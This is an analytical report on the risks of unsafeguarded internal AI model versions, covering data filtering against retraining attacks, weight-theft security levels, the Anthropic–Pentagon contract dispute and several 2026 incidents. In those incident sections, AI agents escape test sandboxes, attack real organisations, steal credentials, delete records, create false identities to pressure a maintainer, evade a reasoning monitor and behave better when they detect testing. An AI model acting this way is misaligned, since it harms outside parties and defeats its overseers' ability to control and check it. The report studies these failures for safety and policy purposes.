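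The researchers then simulated a thief's attack by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. By comparison, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" something withstand several hundred steps of retraining in independent tests.

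Hossain and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, far more than outside testers find. O'Brien and colleagues also got their figure from their own attacks, and they acknowledge that better attacks might succeed sooner.

They also admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour per processor. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Finding the right text to train on may be harder. The text and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and an attacker would need more dangerous material.

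Later work has tried to raise the cost further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training text, then used some of them during pretraining to push the model away from medical knowledge. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text a thief would need to make a model as good at predicting such text as one trained on everything:

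| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with the model's size, which is encouraging because developers would want to use the method on much larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text, and every defence failed within the budgets that Glarou and Jaggi tested.

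The table seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone withstood training on 300 million tokens. Part of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller and trained on far less text, so even the unfiltered ones had learned little medicine, and the filtered ones could easily catch up. Neither result shows how long filtering would protect a model like Astra.

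O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also answer the dangerous questions when the researchers included the relevant text in the prompt. A thief with the right papers could do the same, although someone who can find and understand those papers may not gain much from the model. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the text.

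O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. It is also poorly suited to removing hacking skills, because a model needs to understand software flaws to repair them, and companies sell their models largely on their coding ability.

Most leading developers already do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers had explained precisely what they removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked. The 2026 paper studies a finer method that removes words and passages instead of whole documents.

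They also suggest a use for filtering that would reduce the need for unsafeguarded versions. A developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not get that knowledge. This might serve vetted biology researchers about as well as a restricted configuration does, if a model that looks facts up performs as well as one that has learned them.

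### Where the copy is kept

Even the ordinary weights of a leading model would be valuable to a thief who wanted to use them for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become available for download. One test asked for working exploits against 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run any code the model chose. The most capable models, with their outer safeguards off, achieved this for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 never did, though its own safeguards did not stop it from trying.

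This gap affects how much a helpful-only version adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing a developer's ordinary weights, and that they misuse them half the time. The misuse does 90 units of harm beyond what the thieves could do with the best model they can download. With the helpful-only version it would do 100, because they would lose no time or quality in removing the refusals. By the measure of added risk used for other kinds of bypass, the expected harm from the ordinary weights alone is 0.01 × 0.5 × 90, or 0.45 units a year.

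If the developer keeps the helpful-only version in the same place, guarded equally well, a thief who gets in will take that one. Expected harm rises from 0.45 to 0.50, so the helpful-only version adds 0.05. If researchers instead keep it somewhere easier to reach, and the chance of theft rises to 3%, expected harm becomes 1.50. The helpful-only version then adds 1.05, 21 times as much. Most of that increase comes from the poor storage, since a copy of the ordinary weights left in the same place would have raised expected harm to 1.35.

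A separate store adds risk even if it is as secure as the first, because thieves have two chances. The table includes this case and one with less skilled thieves, who can do only 30 units of harm with the ordinary weights because they struggle to remove the refusals.

| Where the developer keeps the helpful-only version | Added harm, skilled thieves | Added harm, unskilled thieves |
|---|---|---|
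| With the ordinary weights | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| In a second, equally secure store | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Somewhere easier to reach, so theft rises to 3% | 1.05 | 1.35 |

For unskilled thieves, the missing refusals matter more than the less secure storage. If they stole ordinary weights from the same place, expected harm would be 0.45, compared with 1.50 for the helpful-only version. But people who can steal weights from a leading AI company can usually also retrain a model to remove its refusals, or know someone who can. The skilled column is therefore the better guide for most thefts, except when a copy is stored so carelessly that an amateur could take it.

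In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected companies to reduce this. She did not say whether any were helpful-only versions. Research and outside testing give developers reasons to make extra copies of those versions or run them on less protected machines.

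### RAND's security levels

How likely a theft is depends on who is trying. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
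| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking services |
| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights. To reach a given security level, a developer has to defend against every one that its likely attackers could use, so one strong barrier isn't enough.

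Developers seldom state their security level. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) found one statement in Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5, which describes its security as "aligned with RAND SL2". Thiergart, who co-leads a group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some well behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is based on a published audit.

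Anthropic's documents are consistent with that. The security standard it used for its strongest models in 2025 covered organised criminals and corporate spies, but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes some measures closer to SL4. Certain machines run only approved programs, and the network limits how much data can leave. SL4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, which is harder to tamper with. The essay found some signs of similar steps at OpenAI, but fewer details.

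Limits on outgoing data protect model weights well because the files are enormous, so copying them out is slow and the company has time to notice. A helpful-only version is normally as large as the original, so the limits protect it equally well. Smaller secrets can get out too quickly for this to help. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the know-how behind AI systems can leak in a brief conversation, and a developer's record of universal jailbreaks is similarly easy to carry out.

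Security Level 5 (SL5) is still a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first version of the requirements, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to meet them. Thiergart thinks companies will need the government's help, and the work may involve fully disconnecting some systems from other networks.

If leading developers are at about SL3, the outsiders most likely to steal weights are state hacking services. A helpful-only version adds least for them because they can remove refusals most easily themselves. It would add much more for small criminal groups and lone extremists, but SL3 should stop most of them as long as every copy is protected at that level.

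*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should go further and guard their most dangerous internal models, including helpful-only versions, better than their public ones. It recommends protection against the state operations in SL4. The example only partly supports guarding these internal models better than public ones. Refusals are so easy to remove that the theft of a helpful-only version is hardly more dangerous than the theft of the ordinary weights, so there is little point in guarding the helpful-only version more heavily if a thief can take the ordinary weights instead. Extra protection makes more sense for versions with added skills and for models well ahead of anything the developer has released.

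The essay's other main recommendation, a full inventory of internal models, is easier to defend, because a developer can't protect copies it has lost track of. Anthropic's February report groups its internal models under names such as Claude Opus 4.6, apparently without listing each variant, so outsiders can't tell from the report how many unsafeguarded copies exist or how Anthropic stores them.

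### Stealing access instead of weights

An intruder may get only a login, which lets him send requests to a model on the developer's servers but normally doesn't let him retrain it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* mentions researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own retraining service, but a developer can monitor or close that service. Unless the intruder can remove protections this way, he faces whatever safeguards come with the account he has taken over.

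For someone who steals a login, nearly all the gain comes from reaching an unsafeguarded version. A stolen login to Fable 5.1 is worth very little to an attacker, who could open an account instead. A login to Mythos 5.1 with the cyber safeguards off could be worth a great deal, because those safeguards block much of the model's hacking ability. A helpful-only version would also lack the trained refusals.

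Suppose an intruder has a 3% chance each year of getting into an account for the helpful-only version, and a 50% chance of misusing it if he gets in. If he misuses it, he does 40 units of harm before the developer shuts him out, which is less than a thief could do with weights he can keep. The expected harm is 0.6 units a year, nearly all of it from the missing safeguards. That is 12 times the 0.05 units that the same version added for skilled thieves when the developer stored it well.

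Getting a login may also take much less skill than stealing weights. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. Security levels designed to protect weights don't fully cover this kind of intrusion. Limits on outgoing data can stop an attacker from copying a huge file, but they have to let the model's answers through, and the attacker may need only those answers.

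## What harm has come from unreleased or restricted AI systems?

The intrusion into Mythos Preview is one of several cases from 2026 in which an AI system that the public couldn't use caused harm or might have. Drawing mostly on accounts from the organisations involved, the table shows whether each system was unreleased and whether anyone had lifted its safeguards. It takes more argument to establish whether lifting the safeguards caused the harm.

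| Case (2026) | Was the system public? | Had anyone lifted safeguards? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview (April) | No, selected partners only | Not clear | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | The main model was internal, but OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Stolen credentials, source code and private data |
| Anthropic's models break into outside organisations (four incidents, the first in January) | No, Anthropic was testing them internally | Yes, but the models kept their trained refusals | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records |
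| Britain's AI Security Institute runs a hacking challenge 122 times (July) | Mythos 5 was restricted and GPT-5.6 Sol was public | Yes | None found |
| The same institute tests GPT-6 Astra in simulations (September) | No, it used a pre-release version | Not clear | None, because the targets were simulated |

### A contractor's login

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members of a private online forum got into it the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's login with details from another company's data breach to locate the model,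 without needing to steal any weights or find a jailbreak.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which is harder to judge.

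The group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story on April 21, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). There are two explanations for this restraint. The group said it was merely curious, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE reports that the members avoided offensive tasks so that nobody would detect them. The second explanation is more worrying because people who hold back only to avoid getting caught might not do so for long.

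None of these accounts establishes whether the vendor's version had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic's partners used. The case therefore provides good evidence that outsiders can quickly gain access to a restricted model, but little about the effect of removing safeguards.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

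OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments with no internet access, but some got out, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they took credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of machines.

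An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI called it a "pre-release model" in July, but wrote in its August technical report that it had never intended to release the model. The difference matters because an accident involving a model that customers were never going to use can't be counted among the risks of releasing a model, as an accident in a pre-release test could be.

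Both models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. They had no cyber classifiers, none of the standing instructions from OpenAI's products, and no second model to review risky actions. OpenAI also mentioned "reduced cyber refusals" in its July statement, which could mean that it had retrained the models or only that the classifiers were off.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped them?

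OpenAI reports that its customer-facing safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. It also tried giving agents the instructions and software set-up of Codex, its coding product, in place of the plainer instructions it uses in research. This could cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. The model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls the Codex results preliminary, and it was judging its own products after a very public failure.

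Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that the missing classifiers were the main cause of the break-in. A cyber classifier blocks attempts to write exploits, and the agents' task in ExploitGym was to write them, so they could hardly have started the test with the classifiers on. Turning the classifiers off was necessary for the break-in mainly because it was necessary for running the test.

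However, OpenAI could probably have kept the instructions to stay within bounds as a safeguard and still measured the agent's ability accurately. Such instructions needn't hide how well an agent can attack a target it is allowed to attack.

The agents' behaviour began before the July test, in work unrelated to hacking. On May 8 an agent in a training run could not open some files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to attack a nearby service to reach the internet. It failed, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded. OpenAI later found in its records that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this probing had become more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

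The agents then worked on ExploitGym tasks that they may have had no legitimate way to complete. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI's staff also missed chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of the service that held the message board, and they took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

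CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to act as people intend) as of security. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

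Safeguards also hindered the people defending Hugging Face. *An AI Security Facepalm*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, notes that leading commercial models refused to examine the attackers' commands during the response. Restricted configurations exist for this sort of work, so lifting safeguards for the defenders might have helped Hugging Face respond faster.

### Claude in other people's systems

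After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes what happened to each.

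All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

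Anthropic describes the safeguards more specifically than OpenAI does. Its models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that customers' versions have, but they kept their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. Their trained refusals therefore did not prevent any of the three break-ins. This is not very surprising, since Anthropic had asked the models to hack something and told them it was a simulation.

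In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since changed its view and now attributes them partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the model's record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic also disclosed in the assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

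Anthropic then checked which safeguards would have worked in the three original incidents. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the damage as unreal.

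As with ExploitGym, a classifier strict enough to block these attacks would have blocked the exercise too. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

OpenAI's experience with the same testing partner, Irregular, supports this. According to OpenAI (2026), a similar misconfiguration at Irregular let an OpenAI model exploit a real website whose address matched a fictional target's. The two companies train their models separately, so the shared test set-up is the more likely explanation for such similar accidents.

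Meta has also said that its AI systems went astray, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. An agent can exceed its instructions with every safeguard in place, so this does not show that safeguards were lifted.

### Tests with the classifiers off

In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. It deliberately left the internet open, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, to learn what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

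In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone's vigilance.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). AISI had switched off the classifiers for both models, so their absence can't explain the difference. The true gap may be smaller, because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent cases of rule-breaking.

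The design of the challenge also contributed. AISI misconfigured some runs, which gave the agent reason to think it could succeed only by going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI gives no results for the same challenge with the classifiers on, so readers can't tell from these runs how much difference the classifiers would have made.

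AISI has since used full simulations, in which an attack can't hurt anyone. On September 28 it announced that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that its victims install.

By contrast, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that in the company's own test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the announcement for leaving out the less flattering independent results, which OpenAI had put in the system card.

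Both results could be right. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, and a model can improve in one kind of situation while getting worse in another. It may also behave better when it recognises a test, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges in the system card. Neither result helps much with the question of safeguards, because each compares one model with another rather than the same model with and without its safeguards.

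### What the bypass contributed

The Hugging Face case shows that unreleased AI systems can do harm, since most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI had no plans to sell. In January 2025, METR argued that an unreleased model might do harm through its own actions, but it had no example. This case provided one 18 months later. One difference is that METR worried about agents pursuing goals that nobody had given them, while these agents used forbidden means to try to complete their assigned tasks.

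The cases are weaker evidence that internal bypass capabilities are dangerous. The tests did depend on one such capability, running a model with its classifiers off. But AISI describes the practice as common, and Anthropic has run cyber tests since February 2025. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records from tests and training, it found only the four incidents it already knew about, the earliest from January 2026. The more important change was probably that the models had become persistent and skilled enough to get into outside systems, while the test environments still relied on older assumptions. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved.

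None of the incidents made customers' copies less secure. For example, the agents' actions at Hugging Face did not make it easier for a member of the public to get GPT-5.6 Sol to write an exploit. The agents harmed outside organisations by attacking them directly, as one would expect with separate copies without safeguards.

The test incidents also involved no thief or dishonest employee, so they provide almost no evidence of how often someone with access to an unsafeguarded model would choose to misuse it. The only evidence of that comes from the Mythos Preview group, who apparently chose not to misuse the model.

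### Misuse of released models

Criminals and spies have misused AI without access to a developer's internal versions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its publicly available coding tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The group got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

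Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a more automated operation, which the security company Symantec discovered using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers' software searches for models left open to the internet. It then instructs them to plan and carry out break-ins, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The instructions include a jailbreak meant to make commercial models comply. Symantec's decoy captured the instructions but did not carry them out, so the number of real victims is unknown.

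Other criminals steal access to AI models and sell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports findings from Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, that some corporate victims had run up bills of up to $1 million before the thieves lost access. One thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. A resale service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. The direct harm is the bill, which the victim would have to pay even if every safeguard had worked perfectly.

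Released models have clearly caused more known cases of harm. People misuse them deliberately, repeatedly and for profit, while the break-ins by unreleased models all happened during a few companies' tests. However, hundreds of millions of people use released models and very few have access to unreleased ones, so the smaller number of incidents does not mean that each use of an unreleased model is safer.

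Also, the Hugging Face agents took what seemed likely to help them pass a test and weren't trying to cause damage. Someone who gave the same model as much freedom and a malicious purpose could presumably have done far more damage.

Thieves who sell stolen access to AI systems could also start selling access to restricted configurations. They usually get in with a stolen cloud credential, and one stolen from a vetted company may give access to a model with reduced cyber safeguards.

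### No confirmed theft

As of late 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a helpful-only version or any other unsafeguarded model. The nearest case is a pair of breaches in October at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders took billing information, datasets and "other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that intruders also accessed partly built AI models. Neither article suggests that anyone had removed the models' safeguards.

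The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring, because both the developers and the victims were slow to notice this year's break-ins. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, and only after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. When it first contacted the organisations that Claude had broken into, the two it reached had not detected anything.

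## Does having an unsafeguarded version make it harder to refuse a government?

A government may be able to order a developer to supply an unsafeguarded model, so it may not need to steal one. Good security does not reduce this risk. How serious the risk is depends on the law, how much the government wants the model, and perhaps whether the developer already has one.

The nearest real case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. In February 2026, the Department gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, and punished the company when it refused. The Department wanted different contract terms, not a helpful-only version of Claude, but the dispute shows that a government can punish a developer for refusing its demands.

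### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department has had dedicated models, called Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) recounts what followed.

Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its public terms. They let the Department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system makes the final decision to attack a target.

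In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that the law had not anticipated. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, points out that agencies can already legally buy Americans' location data, browsing histories and financial records, and that AI can now combine these into a detailed picture of someone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not rule out this kind of surveillance.

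On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work. Or the Department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders first, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

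Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Department and others up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. According to the Internet Governance Project, the Department used Claude in its attack on Iran the next day, so it evidently still needed the model.

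The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), an article for the law firm Jones Walker, says the government invoked the act, but Lin reports only the threat. The article is right that the courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to change its product's safety features.

### What signing would have changed

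Lee and colleagues also describe the ultimatum as a demand to remove Claude's safety guardrails. This conflates the promises in a contract with the behaviour of the model, which are important to separate in this dispute.

Lin found that the two exclusions were "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude. A monitoring program on Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If Anthropic had signed, the Department would have had the same model, with the same weights.

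Galligan doubts that the model would have stayed the same for long. He expects it to change the first time it refuses something an official wants and the official points to the new contract. Claude could refuse a request that the contract allows, because its training also shapes what it will do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, found that the model refused some of its prompts. Without being ordered to, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem because a customer with a good reason had complained.

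There is less evidence of such conflicts on military networks. Galligan himself cites Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who said that Anthropic's safeguards had never been triggered on those networks. The Department might therefore have used Claude for years under the new terms without needing a different model.

Retraining a model to refuse less adds to the risk from internal bypass capabilities because it creates a new set of weights that somebody has to store and guard. Deleting a clause from a contract gives a customer permission without creating anything a thief could copy.

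### The Department's own fear of a backdoor

The Department's basic position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

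Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, added a technical argument in a March 2 memo. He wrote that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed one of the company's red lines.

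Michael and Galligan were therefore using "backdoor" to mean opposite things. Galligan meant a version of Claude without its limits, while Michael meant the developer's ability to add limits that the customer doesn't want.

The claim about interference during an operation failed in court. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Department has it. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the same. Anthropic also cannot update a delivered model the way a company would update ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

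The government then changed its argument. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger lay in future versions. They argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgements.

Any AI developer, not only Anthropic, has the technical ability to hide a limit in its model. Ordinary testing might well miss it, as the experiments with password-locked models suggest. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of this kind, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried or planned any sabotage.

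Michael also had a more practical complaint. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations beyond its usage terms. Even so, a military would understandably not want to call a supplier for permission in an emergency.

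### Two laws and two rulings

The Department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
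| Ruling | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (September 25) |
| Free-speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Congress had written Section 3252 to address covert sabotage, not a supplier that argues openly about its contract. The evidence of bad faith included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

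The appeals court in Washington had been more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

In September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he concluded that the Department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon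 Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as "manipulating" it, even though Anthropic did so openly.

Katsas's description seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual, unless Lin was describing the model the Department already had and Katsas was describing what Anthropic could train into the next one. The majority also relied on Claude's refusals to do certain tasks for government users. If these were the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they involved the commercial model and are weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves.

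Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under the decision, contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled national security threats.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's argument that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

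Neither court considered an order to supply a model. Both cases were about whether the government could punish a company for refusing its terms, and a government can apply that kind of pressure whether or not the developer has an unsafeguarded version. But if the Washington ruling stands, a company that trains limits into a military model may be creating a supply chain risk, so developers that want the Department's business have a reason to train in fewer limits.

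### The argument from backdoors

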